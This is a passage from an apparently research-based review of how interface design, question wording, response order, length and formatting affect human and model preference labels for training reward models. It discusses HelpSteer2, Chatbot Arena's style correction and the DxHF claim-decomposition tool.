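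Recording strength of preference adds almost no work for annotators, since one click can record both the preferred response and the margin. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using this strength, m, which ranged from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The first subtracts m from the score gap inside the loss, so the reward model has to score the preferred response more than m above the other before the loss becomes small. The second multiplies the ordinary loss by m.

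Suppose the annotator says one response is "much better" and the reward model scores that response one point higher. The ordinary loss is 0.31. Multiplying the loss by m gives 0.94, while subtracting m from the score difference gives 2.13. Subtracting m therefore penalises this correct prediction more than the ordinary loss penalises scoring the preferred response one point lower (1.31).

Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score.

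| Labels and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities, squared error | 92.4 |
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences, strength subtracted | 91.5 |
| Preferences, strength as a multiplier | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with strength as a multiplier | 93.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then the same ratings converted to pairs | 92.9 |

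Ratings and preferences performed about equally well, provided that the loss made good use of preference strength. Training on ratings and then on preferences gave the best result in the table, and replacing the preferences with ones derived from ratings removed the gain. This suggests that the comparisons added information the ratings lacked. However, the differences are small, and the team used RewardBench itself to choose which saved version of each model to report, so gaps of less than a point are hard to trust.

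Wang and colleagues found a larger difference when they used DPO to train one chat model on the collected preferences and another on pairs derived from the ratings. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges a model's responses against a baseline, the first scored 40.4% and the second 32.6%. The starting model scored 38.1%, so training on the converted ratings lowered its score.

The additional answers helped less. Rating four more qualities lowered the RewardBench score slightly, although a developer can use those ratings to see whether a response lost on correctness or on verbosity. The written reasons took a lot of typing, averaging nearly 500 characters each. Reward models trained to write out a reason and then a verdict scored 88.1, while models of the same type trained on the verdict alone scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues caution that the reasons were free-form and the dataset small. Reasons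 may still be worth collecting to check the annotators' work, but this experiment doesn't support collecting them as training data.

### Rating first and comparing second

HelpSteer2 collected ratings before preferences, and so does a more recent commercial tool. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese social platform RedNote collects judgements of its AI search answers. Annotators first score each response on its own against minimum requirements, such as factual grounding, safety and correct format. They then see the responses side by side and say which is better overall. The training data is split the same way, with yes/no labels for objective requirements and preference pairs for matters of taste, such as how rich or concise an answer is.

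Scoring minimum requirements separately from other qualities addresses a weakness of a single preference label, which records only the final balance of good and bad points. RedNote's reward multiplies the two scores. If a response about leftover rice says that a night on the counter is harmless, it fails a factual requirement and gets less credit for everything else, including good advice on reheating. In a simple average, enough good points could make up for the error.

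Wu and colleagues report that the finished system reduced repeat searches by 2.81% in live tests. That result is for the whole system, and nobody has published a test of question order. Rating first makes annotators consider each response individually, which should help with long texts. But it also commits them to a position before they compare the responses, which may be one reason why the ratings and comparisons agreed so well in HelpSteer2. A developer could test this by reversing the order for a random half of the annotators.

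### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators can also compare responses to different prompts. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, asked annotators which of two responses better answered its own prompt. In one example, one user asks why a dog without fleas keeps scratching, and the response suggests dry skin and a bath. Another user asks for a chili recipe, and the response says it has no experience in cooking. Each response had lost a comparison with another response to the same prompt. When annotators compared these two, they preferred the one about the dog because it at least answered the question.

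The study used Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data. When both responses had won their ordinary comparisons, or both had lost, annotators preferred one of them in 71% of cases. When one had won and the other had lost, annotators preferred the one that had lost in 19% of cases and called a tie in 28%. The paper treats this as evidence that preferences depend on context. A simpler explanation is that a response can beat a terrible rival and still be worse than one that lost to an excellent rival. Some of these results would therefore occur even if every annotator had fixed and consistent preferences.

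Comparisons across prompts are attractive in theory because they can make Bradley-Terry scores comparable between prompts. Scores from ordinary comparisons only have meaning within one prompt.

To train on them, the team modified DPO to use the joint probability of the prompt and response, which is the probability of the prompt multiplied by the probability of the response given the prompt. They called the result Joint Preference Optimization. When both responses answer the same prompt, the prompt's probability cancels out and the loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss.

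In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the new method beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue, but it learned from about twice as many comparisons. With equal amounts of data, it led by 4.2 points on summaries. GPT-3.5 supplied the training labels and judged the results, so these gains are weak evidence about human preferences.

For long responses, the bigger problem is the extra work for the annotator, who has to understand two prompts and compare texts that share no facts to check against each other. Comparing them is almost like rating each one alone without a written scale. Human agreement fell from 69% to 62% on summaries and from 70.1% to 68.8% on dialogue. The paper also warns against mixing very different prompts, such as how to cook fried rice and how to steal a neighbour's wifi, because an annotator who prefers the cooking answer may only be reacting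 to the request.

### How the question is worded

"Which response is better?" leaves the annotator to decide what "better" means. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how far instructions and wording can push people towards one meaning. They used simple driving games instead of text. A van moves around a grid, loses a point for each move, picks up coins worth a point and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. Participants learned the rules, watched pairs of short routes and said which they preferred.

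The experimenters tried to steer the people comparing routes towards one of two standards. The "score so far" standard ranks routes by the points they have collected. The "good decisions" standard ranks them by how little they have wasted of the score that was possible from the start. A van that collects two coins while driving away from its destination does well on the first standard but badly on the second.

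Some participants saw the relevant number next to each route. Others took a training course in which they calculated it, practised on 12 pairs with feedback, and then answered a question that named the standard. The table shows the share of labels that matched the intended standard, with and without the change.

| Change | Standard | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
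| Show the number | Good decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train the annotators | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train the annotators | Good decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train in one game, label in another | Score so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train in one game, label in another | Good decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Showing the number worked even though nobody told participants to use it. But the method is impractical, because a developer who could calculate the right number wouldn't need human labels. Training is practical, but it failed for the harder standard in the new game. Participants who had learned that standard had more trouble staying focused, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating it in an unfamiliar game was too tiring.

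Changing only the question had a much weaker effect. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but statistically significant shift in the labels towards the score so far. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant change, perhaps because people already leaned that way. In a version of the game with random teleports, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly moved people towards a standard the experimenters hadn't intended. The experimenters had chosen their questions by voting among themselves, which evidently doesn't guarantee that participants will read a question as intended.

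These experiments were small, with 9 or 10 people per group for everything except showing the number. The significance tests treated each person's roughly 50 labels as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Labels that followed the taught standard were not always better, either. Participants trained to judge by the score so far rated their agreement with that standard at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for good decisions, and a reward model trained on their labels performed comparatively poorly. Annotators can learn to apply a rule they don't believe in, but whether a developer should teach them one is a separate question.

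The games also had an exact scoring rule that every participant knew, so the experimenters could calculate which label each standard required. A long answer about food safety has no such rule. The question's wording may matter more for such an answer, because "better" has more possible meanings. It may instead matter less, because annotators short of time may skim the question along with the text.

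## Arranging the responses on the screen

Even an annotator who skims the text can see which response comes first, which is longer and which has headings and lists, and any of these can influence the label. The tool completely controls the order of the responses, and it also determines how many questions appear at once and how much formatting the annotator sees.

### Which response comes first

Most tools show the two responses side by side, so people who read from left to right usually start with the left one. On a phone, the second response normally sits below the first. Reading order could favor either response. The first may set the standard for judging the second, but the second is fresher in memory when the annotator chooses.

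In the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour the response they read last, or that stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often. Response 2 also had the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of pairs and the lower in 33.9%. These ratings don't show which explanation is right, because the same annotators gave them with both responses on the screen.

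The strength of the preferences is a better clue. Response 2 was "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and Response 1 in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 points of Response 2's 5.1-point lead. The clearer verdicts split almost evenly, 23.1% to 21.7%. If the models in second place were much stronger, they should have won more of the clear verdicts too, whereas a habit of favouring the latest text would mostly affect close calls. This is weak evidence for the habit, since slightly stronger models might also win by small margins.

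Other datasets don't show the same preference. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,205 comparisons in seven languages and asked about five qualities in each comparison. Excluding ties, annotators preferred the *first* response in 58% to 64% of judgements on every quality except safety. Here too, the cause could be position or stronger models appearing first more often. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found no significant position preference among its human annotators.

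In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) tested whether the position of the responses affected verdicts. Annotators compared answers in ten Indian languages on smartphones, and 10% of the pairs appeared a second time with the responses swapped. On average, more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same, and the changes that did occur include ordinary inconsistency as well as any effect of position. However, each verdict combined three votes, which hides some individual inconsistencies, and annotators who saw both copies may have remembered their first answer. The responses were also limited to 300 words.

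Position effects in people therefore look small, and their direction is hard to predict. None of these studies examined long responses separately, where an annotator may finish reading the first text minutes before choosing.

### What random order does and doesn't fix

A developer can remove the average effect of position by randomizing which side each response appears on, without knowing what causes the effect. Suppose annotators compare models X and Y 100 times. In 90 comparisons they decide by the text, and each model wins 45. In the other ten they can't decide, so they click the response on the right. If the tool always puts Y on the right, Y wins 55 to 45 and looks better. If the tool chooses the sides at random, each model gets five of those ten clicks on average, for a result of about 50 to 50.

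The ten labels still record a side of the screen instead of a preference, and some mark the worse response as better. This hardly matters for a ranking of models, which depends on averages. In a reward model's training data, these labels are random errors. They would do more damage if Y were always on the right, because the reward model would learn to favour whatever is typical of Y's writing.

Showing each pair in both orders helps to find the labels affected by position. An annotator who picks the response on the right whenever the choice is hard will choose X in one order and Y in the other, and the tool can then record a tie or drop the pair. Careless annotators also contradict themselves, but without a position effect they should pick the left side both times about as often as the right side both times, so an excess on one side is due to position.

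Showing every pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons, and annotators who recognise a pair may repeat their answer. For most projects it makes sense to randomise the order of every pair, store that order with the label and repeat only a small sample. The stored order is enough to measure the average effect of position. Randomising would also have separated the two explanations for the HelpSteer2 gap, since it puts stronger models on each side equally often.

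### One screen or several

Tools that ask several questions about each item must also order them and divide them between screens, if there is more than one. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) compared five layouts in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They recruited 917 annotators through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and randomly assigned each person to one layout. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000, judging whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. In every layout, three people labelled each tweet.

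| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across layouts, even though the tweets were the same. The single screen produced the fewest positive labels for both questions. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. However, annotators using the single screen ticked whichever categories applied, while the other layouts asked about each category separately. Someone who has ticked "offensive language"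 could satisfice by moving on without thinking about hate speech. The low figures may therefore come from the tick boxes rather than the shared screen.

In three of the four comparisons between matching layouts, annotators also gave a category fewer positive labels when its question came second. The largest drop was in offensive language, from 59.0% when annotators labelled all the tweets for it first to 54.4% when they did so last. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired annotators may have done worse work in the second round.

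An earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarise, found a bigger effect. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The rate for offensive language changed little (35.4% and 33.8%).

Layout also changed the labels of individual tweets. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet and measured agreement between layouts with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. However, ordinary disagreement between annotators accounts for an unknown part of the difference between layouts, as in Bansal's comparison of formats.

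The team then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout, using BERT, a small language model, and tested all of them on labels pooled from the five layouts. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and negative cases. For offensive language, the classifier trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2% and the others 79.2% to 80.2%. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. The classifiers didn't do best on test labels from their own layouts, as would be expected if each had learned the labelling patterns specific to its layout. Part of the layout effect apparently disappears in training.

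These were short texts and category labels, so the percentages don't show how often a preference between two long responses would change. Some of the layouts would also be impractical for preference labelling. Going through all the pairs once for accuracy and again for style means reading every response twice, which adds little time for a tweet but a lot for a page of text. A developer working with long responses mainly has to choose between showing all the questions on one page and showing them one at a time beside the same text. Kern's results support requiring an answer to every question, avoiding "tick all that apply", and keeping the order fixed or recording it. They also suggest asking the most important question before annotators get tired.

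### Length, and what it stands for

In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators favoured the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, with a tie counted as half a choice for each response. That figure averages seven languages and all five qualities, including safety, where annotators gave a tie 94.6% of the time and so pulled the average towards 50%. For overall quality, the figure is 67.8%, ranging from 58.3% in Norwegian to 86.7% in Hindi, with English at 60.9%. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this preference, because the annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, checked facts when needed and wrote a reason for every judgement.

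Watts and colleagues found a slight preference for the longer response that grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the difference passed 100 words. They suspect that the longest answers contained gibberish, since many of the models were poor at the languages involved. In *Cheems*, people also favoured longer responses when the difference was moderate, but tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was very large.

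Studies that report little or no effect of length don't necessarily contradict these results. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were slightly longer than rejected ones on average, but that length alone could not distinguish them. In *PRIMEAPE*, always guessing that annotators had picked the longer response would be right about 60% of the time, only a little better than chance. Such a tendency explains few individual labels, but a reward model can still learn it from thousands of them.

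Extra words may be worth having, so none of these figures measures a bias. It is reasonable to prefer a longer answer about leftover rice if the extra words explain how to reheat the rice safely, but a mistake if they just repeat that food safety is important. To tell these cases apart, an experiment has to change the length while keeping the content the same.

The closest attempt on long texts is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which had 51 practising lawyers judge work on 30 legal tasks, such as summarising contract terms for a client or drafting questions for jurors. A model wrote several versions of each document, with instructions to make them "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision and other respects. When lawyers compared two versions, they preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. That version was also the longer one in 99.3% of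 comparisons, and an excellent document was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. The size of the difference in length didn't seem to matter, as lawyers chose the higher level in 64.0% of comparisons where the lengths were closest and in 65.7% where they were furthest apart.

Yang and colleagues then reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by the same amount it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new target was 1,400. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons with the rewritten documents. They had preferred the excellent document 70.3% of the time when it was longer, but only 43.7% when it was shorter.

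To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the team assumed that length helps the excellent document when it is longer exactly as much as it hurts when it is shorter:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

L is the part of the preference for excellent documents associated with length, and Q is the rest. L is half the difference between the two results, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. About two thirds of the preference was therefore associated with length, but the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval for Q of 0.7 to 13.2 points.

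The experiment still doesn't prove a bias. The model wrote a new text instead of padding the old one, so the 1,400-word version may cover points that the 600-word version left out. Some lawyers may have been right to change their minds. A cleaner test would add only repetition to the weaker document, or have other experts list the points that each version covers.

The timing suggests that many lawyers relied on something quicker than reading. Each lawyer who compared documents for a task saw three documents in three pairs, and the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. The published length differences imply that three documents typically totalled around 4,000 words. Reading them once would take 15 minutes at the essay examiners' pace of about 270 words a minute, but three median comparisons take less than six. Yang and colleagues say the speed may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring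 the longer document. Length is easy to judge without reading, so it could influence choices most when the texts are long.

### Formatting, tone and statistical correction

Formatting and tone can also make a response look better without changing its content. Watts and colleagues read through some of the results and noticed that annotators tended to prefer answers with good formatting, everyday language and examples, though the researchers did not test this in an experiment.

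Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write answers in more or less assertive styles and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors when the answer sounded confident. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. A confident tone is harmful in a way that length often isn't, because it can hide the errors annotators are supposed to catch.

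Chatbot Arena deals with style after the votes are in. The ranking that Chiang and colleagues described in early 2024 calculated each model's score from wins and losses alone. Later that year, in a post called *Does Style Matter?*, the Arena team added the style of the responses to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + β × d)

Here s is a model's score, d is the difference in style between the two responses and β is how strongly that difference sways voters. The calculation estimates the scores and β together from all the votes. The team did this for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length, d is the difference in length divided by the total length (before some rescaling), so responses of 300 and 200 words give 100/500, or 0.2. If β were 1, two equally good models would split the votes 55 to 45 in favour of the longer response. The adjusted scores would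 not count that advantage as quality.

Length mattered far more than the formatting features. After the adjustment, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among those that rose.

Like the rest of the evidence on length, the correction can't separate useful detail from padding, so a model that writes longer answers because it covers more may lose credit it deserves. It also changes only the ranking and leaves the votes as they were. Anyone who trains on the votes has to deal with the style effects separately, for example by including a length term in the reward model's loss and leaving it out when scoring new responses.

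A tool could instead try to reduce these effects through the screen layout. Side-by-side columns make a difference in length obvious, because one column ends first. Panels of equal height with their own scroll bars would make it less obvious, but they also hide text, and an annotator might never scroll to the end. Showing both responses as plain text removes headings and bold phrases, along with any help they gave the reader. If users will see formatted answers, annotators would also be judging a version that users never see. The studies above changed or compared the texts, not how they were displayed, so a developer would have to test either idea.

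### Do model judges react to layout in the same way?

Using models instead of human labellers is also a cheap way to test a layout, but it is only useful if the models respond to the layout as people do, and several 2026 studies suggest that they don't.

Mikhailov and colleagues gave twelve models the *PRIMEAPE* comparisons in both orders. On average, the models chose whichever response came first in both orders 15.0% of the time, and whichever came second 4.2% of the time, but the models varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, chose whichever came first in both orders 45.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position preference, and GPT-5 slightly favoured the second response. In *Cheems*, GPT-4o generally preferred the later response, while people showed no clear preference for either position.

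The models also favoured length more than people did: they chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, while the annotators chose it in 60.2%. When the two lengths were within 25% of each other, models and people hardly differed in their judgements of overall quality. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, the models chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. In this range, the annotators in *Cheems* and *PARIKSHA* seemed to stop favouring longer responses.

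People may respond to the letters "A" and "B" as well as to position. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) separated the two effects by swapping the positions, the letters, or both. They tested three decision models, which return a choice and its probability without written reasoning. On pairs of summaries, Jev gave whichever summary came second an advantage of 6.1 percentage points. Clef Flash was unaffected by position but favoured the letter B by 8.2 points, and on pairs of jokes it favoured A by 8.6. Agrawal and Mamidi didn't test people, but the same swaps in a labelling tool would show whether a lean towards one side comes from the text's position or its letter.

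The most direct comparison between people and models is Reiter, Kern and colleagues' *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), which had seven models label Kern's 3,000 tweets under twelve designs, three times each. Asking both questions together rather than separately lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by about 6 points, but raised the models' share by 2.7 points when the question about offensive language came first and by 1.1 when it came second. The versions given to people and models weren't identical, since people had tick boxes and the models gave a separate label for each category.

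Overall, the models were also more sensitive to design than people were. Across the designs most comparable to those used with people, the models' share of positive labels had a standard deviation of 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 for people. Showing six tweets at once instead of one lowered the share of tweets the models labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average. It raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for the other four.

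Repeating the same request doesn't reveal these effects. When Reiter and colleagues ran one design three times on one model, the labels agreed with a median kappa of 0.91, but between designs the median was 0.76. A model tested with only one layout can therefore look very reliable even if its labels depend on that layout.

For pairwise comparisons, the closest evidence on whether to use one screen or several comes from asking models all the questions in one request or splitting them up. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how well the models' verdicts matched the annotators' on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives A, B and tie equal weight. Splitting the five questions into five requests lowered the score by only 0.2 points on average, but by 3.0 when the models also had to write a reason for each verdict. The study didn't test this on the annotators, who always saw the five questions together.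 People and models reacted very differently to Kern's layouts, so a layout that suits a model judge may not suit the people using the tool.

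## Breaking responses into linked claims

Shi and colleagues built DxHF, a tool that shows annotators short statements in place of paragraphs and draws links between statements on the same subject. They knew of no earlier attempt to improve preference labels by showing annotators anything other than the two texts. Reordering the responses or spreading the questions over several screens still leaves annotators with the same text to read.

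### How DxHF works

Ordinary software cuts each response into sentences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then splits every sentence into atomic claims, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. One of the paper's examples is a sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films and is now developing a feature. It becomes four claims: he has acting roles, he has written two short films, he has directed two short films, and he is developing a feature. Someone who reads only these claims can't tell that he wrote and directed the same two films. Shi and colleagues wrote the prompt to keep GPT-4o to the words of the original, though it occasionally adds or changes some.

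A smaller model scores each claim's relevance from 0 to 1, using the conversation as context. Relevant claims appear in dark text and less relevant ones in lighter grey. The claims keep the order of the original text unless the annotator clicks a button to sort them by relevance.

DxHF links claims across the two responses by turning each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then connecting claims whose lists are similar. GPT-4o supplies a keyword for each link. When the annotator hovers over a keyword, the tool highlights both claims and the passages they came from. Shi and colleagues also tried coloured backgrounds and direct links between claims, but found both too cluttered.

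In the leftover-rice example, response A might say: "Throw it away if you left it out overnight, but it's fine today if you put it in the fridge soon after cooking." Response B might say: "Leaving it on the counter overnight does no harm, and you can reheat it in a microwave with a splash of water." DxHF could show these two sentences as follows, with invented relevance scores in brackets:

| Claims from A | Keyword | Claims from B |
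|---|---|---|
| Throw it away if you left it out overnight (0.9) | Overnight | Leaving it on the counter overnight does no harm (0.9) |
| It's fine today if you put it in the fridge soon after cooking (0.8) | | |
| | | You can reheat it in a microwave (0.6) |
| | | Add a splash of water (0.2) |

A line now joins the two claims about the counter, which were far apart in the full text. The line shows only that the claims are similar in meaning. Claims that contradict each other can be as similar in this sense as claims that agree, so the annotator still has to notice the contradiction. The screen also doesn't show which claim is true. A claim without a link may mean that the other response left something out, as A did with reheating advice.

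The claim view in DxHF is optional. The screen opens with the two full texts side by side. A "decompose" button moves them to the edges and shows the claims between them, and folding the view restores the plain comparison. Either way, the annotator picks A or B, so the tool stores the same kind of preference data as other comparison interfaces. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) lists DxHF beside the older interfaces used for HH-RLHF and InstructGPT, which show annotators the responses as the models wrote them.

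### The decomposition principle

Shi and colleagues base the design on the decomposition principle, the idea that people judge better when they break a hard question into easier ones. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested it on 151 business students. Some students estimated a quantity directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Others estimated components such as the population, the share of people who smoked and how much each smoker used, and their answers were combined to calculate the quantity.

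In one group, the median direct estimate for tobacco was wrong by a factor of 103, and the median decomposed estimate by a factor of 2.1. The error factor fell less in the other two groups, from 18.0 to 7.4 and from 9.0 to 5.7. Decomposition did worse in only one of the 13 comparisons. It made almost no difference for the number of American families, which students could already estimate fairly well.

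Armstrong and colleagues expected an improvement because people consider more factors, a computer can combine the parts better than a person can in their head, and errors in the parts tend to cancel out.

Later experiments found that decomposition doesn't always help. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people estimate ten quantities. Decomposition made estimates more accurate for five of the six large quantities, which ran from millions to billions, but less accurate for three of the four small ones. Direct estimates of yearly immigration from Argentina to the United States were typically wrong by a factor of 5, and decomposed estimates by a factor of 47. For decomposition to help, the parts must be easier to judge than the whole, and their errors must not all go in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

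Only some of this carries over to preference labelling. DxHF may well get annotators to consider more factors, but it has no formula for combining them. Annotators still weigh the claims in their heads, so there is no calculation in which their errors could cancel out. A claim also isn't necessarily easier to judge than the response it came from. An annotator who knows little about food safety will have as much trouble judging "Leaving it on the counter overnight does no harm" in a list as in a paragraph. However, the list makes the claim easier to find, which is a large part of the work.

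### Simulated annotators

Before recruiting people, Shi and colleagues tested the idea on simulated annotators, using 50 pairs from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o scored each text's helpfulness from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry formula then turned the gap between two scores, multiplied by β, into a choice. The value of β sets how reliably the annotator follows the scores. At β = 0 the choice is random, with even odds. At β = 10, the highest value tested, the annotator usually picks the higher-scoring text even when the gap is small.

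The simulated annotators scored responses in four ways. The first method gave each full response a single score. The other three scored individual claims and added up the scores, counting all the claims, only those with a relevance of at least 0.3, or the relevant claims with linked ones counted again. This last method matched the reference labels best at every level of reliability (β). All three claim-based methods beat full-response scoring below β = 2, and the accuracy of decomposition levelled off above about β = 3.

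The paper describes the claim-based scores as averages, but its formulas add up the scores of individual claims, which favours responses with more claims. Suppose GPT-4o scores A's two claims about rice at 0.9 each, B's dangerous claim at 0.3, and B's two reheating claims at 0.8 each. A totals 1.8 and B totals 1.9, so an annotator with β = 10 would choose B, the dangerous response, 73% of the time. With averages, A would score higher, at 0.9 to B's 0.63.

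Adding scores also makes the simulated annotators less random. If GPT-4o scores two full responses 0.8 and 0.6, an annotator with β = 1 picks the better one 55% of the time. If each response instead has ten claims with those same scores, the totals are 8 and 6, and the same annotator picks the better one 88% of the time. Summing multiplies the gap by ten, which has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 10, even though the annotator's judgement hasn't improved. This alone could produce the advantage at low reliability, so the simulation is poor evidence that claims would help an unreliable human.

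### A test with 160 people

For the main experiment, the team recruited 160 native English speakers through Prolific. Each person made five comparisons with DxHF and five with a plain screen in the same visual style. Half started with DxHF and half with the plain screen. They said which response was more helpful and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. The team excluded people who answered in less than 10 seconds.

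With DxHF, participants matched the reference label 66.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% on the plain screen. Each screen produced 800 labels, so the 4.7-point gain amounts to about 38 more matches. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the screens were equally good. Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. Many participants said it helped them spot differences in complicated answers, while others found it distracting when the question was simple.

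A judgement can match the reference label and still be wrong. Each HH-RLHF label is a single annotator's choice, although Shi and colleagues describe the labels as popular votes, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with only 63% of a sample. *RLTHF* (2025), a paper on sending only some comparisons to people, gives further evidence of errors. The predictions of a reward model trained on all the HH-RLHF labels differed from 25% of them, and reversing those labels raised the score of a model trained with DPO from 51.0 to 55.7. Some of the reversed labels may have been unusual preferences rather than mistakes, but reversing them would be unlikely to raise the score if the dataset had few errors.

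People don't agree with their own earlier choices much more often than this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of personalised answers after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The task was different and allowed ties, but this suggests that 66.3% agreement between two people may be near the limit for close calls.

Errors in the reference labels could make DxHF look worse or better than it is. Random errors hide part of any improvement. If 20% of the labels were wrong at random, the published figures would mean that annotators actually chose the better response 69.3% of the time on the plain screen and 77.2% with DxHF, a gain of nearly 8 points. But if the original annotator overlooked a false claim and DxHF leads people to overlook it too, the study would count that as an improvement.

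Errors are also unlikely to average out over only ten comparisons. A rise from 40% to 87% on one comparison, with no change on the other nine, would produce the whole 4.7-point gain. The significance test shows that the result would probably hold for other people, but not that it would hold for other texts.

To arrive at those ten comparisons, Shi and colleagues removed responses of fewer than five sentences and pairs that differed by more than 30 words. The second filter has one advantage, which is that participants couldn't do well just by picking the much longer response. They also removed questions that called for specialist knowledge, including cooking recipes and "What is a logical fallacy?" They would probably have removed the rice question too, because it needs some knowledge of food safety. DxHF's results therefore apply to moderately long answers on everyday subjects. A response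 of 50 sentences might contain 100 claims, so comparing two of them would fill the screen with 200 claims and the links between them, which would itself be a long text.

#### The less certain participants

The paper reports a larger gain of 6.4 points among the 138 participants who were less certain of their answers, a group that excludes anyone who rated their certainty at 5. But participants gave these ratings after using the tool, so the tool could have changed who was in the group.

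DxHF could appear to improve accuracy on less certain answers without changing anyone's choices. Suppose people gave 100 less certain answers on the plain screen, and 60 matched the reference. If DxHF made people fully certain of ten answers that didn't match, those ten would leave the group, and 60 of the remaining 90 would match. Accuracy would seem to rise by 6.7 points, from 60% to 66.7%. Several participants said that DxHF made them more confident, so this could have affected the results.

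A tool can avoid the problem by collecting a judgement before it offers help. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes a tool for comparing responses that may leak private information. Annotators first submit a preference and explain it, and only then see an AI-written summary of the information in each response, which notes anything that appears in only one. Like DxHF, the tool leaves the verdict to the annotator. Asking annotators how certain they are at the first step would identify the hesitant ones before the summary could influence them. However, people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just defended in writing.

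People may have done better with DxHF partly because they spent an extra 18 seconds looking at the responses. If so, a prompt to read both texts again might have worked as well, but the experiment did not include that control.

### Removing the links or the shading

In another experiment, 36 people each made three comparisons with each of three versions of DxHF: the full version, one without links, and one without relevance shading. This gave 108 labels per version.

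| Version | Average usefulness rating | Match with reference label |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 4.31 | 66.7% |
| No links | 3.94 | 65.7% |
| No relevance shading | 3.81 | About 63% |

People found the full version more useful, and the differences were statistically significant. The differences in accuracy were small enough that they could easily be chance. With 108 labels per version, the full version got one more match than the version without links and about four more than the version without shading. Shi and colleagues conclude that the full version performs best, but the experiment doesn't show that either feature improves the labels. It also didn't include a plain screen, so it can't show whether a bare list of claims would do better than paragraphs.

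A developer short of time could reasonably start with the list alone, because the links are the most complicated part of the tool to build and the best evidence for them is that people liked them.

### What splitting can lose

DxHF uses a language model to break responses into claims, so the model's mistakes can mislead annotators. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but say that the claims stay close to the original wording and order, that the full text is always available, and that annotators decide whether to unfold the claims.

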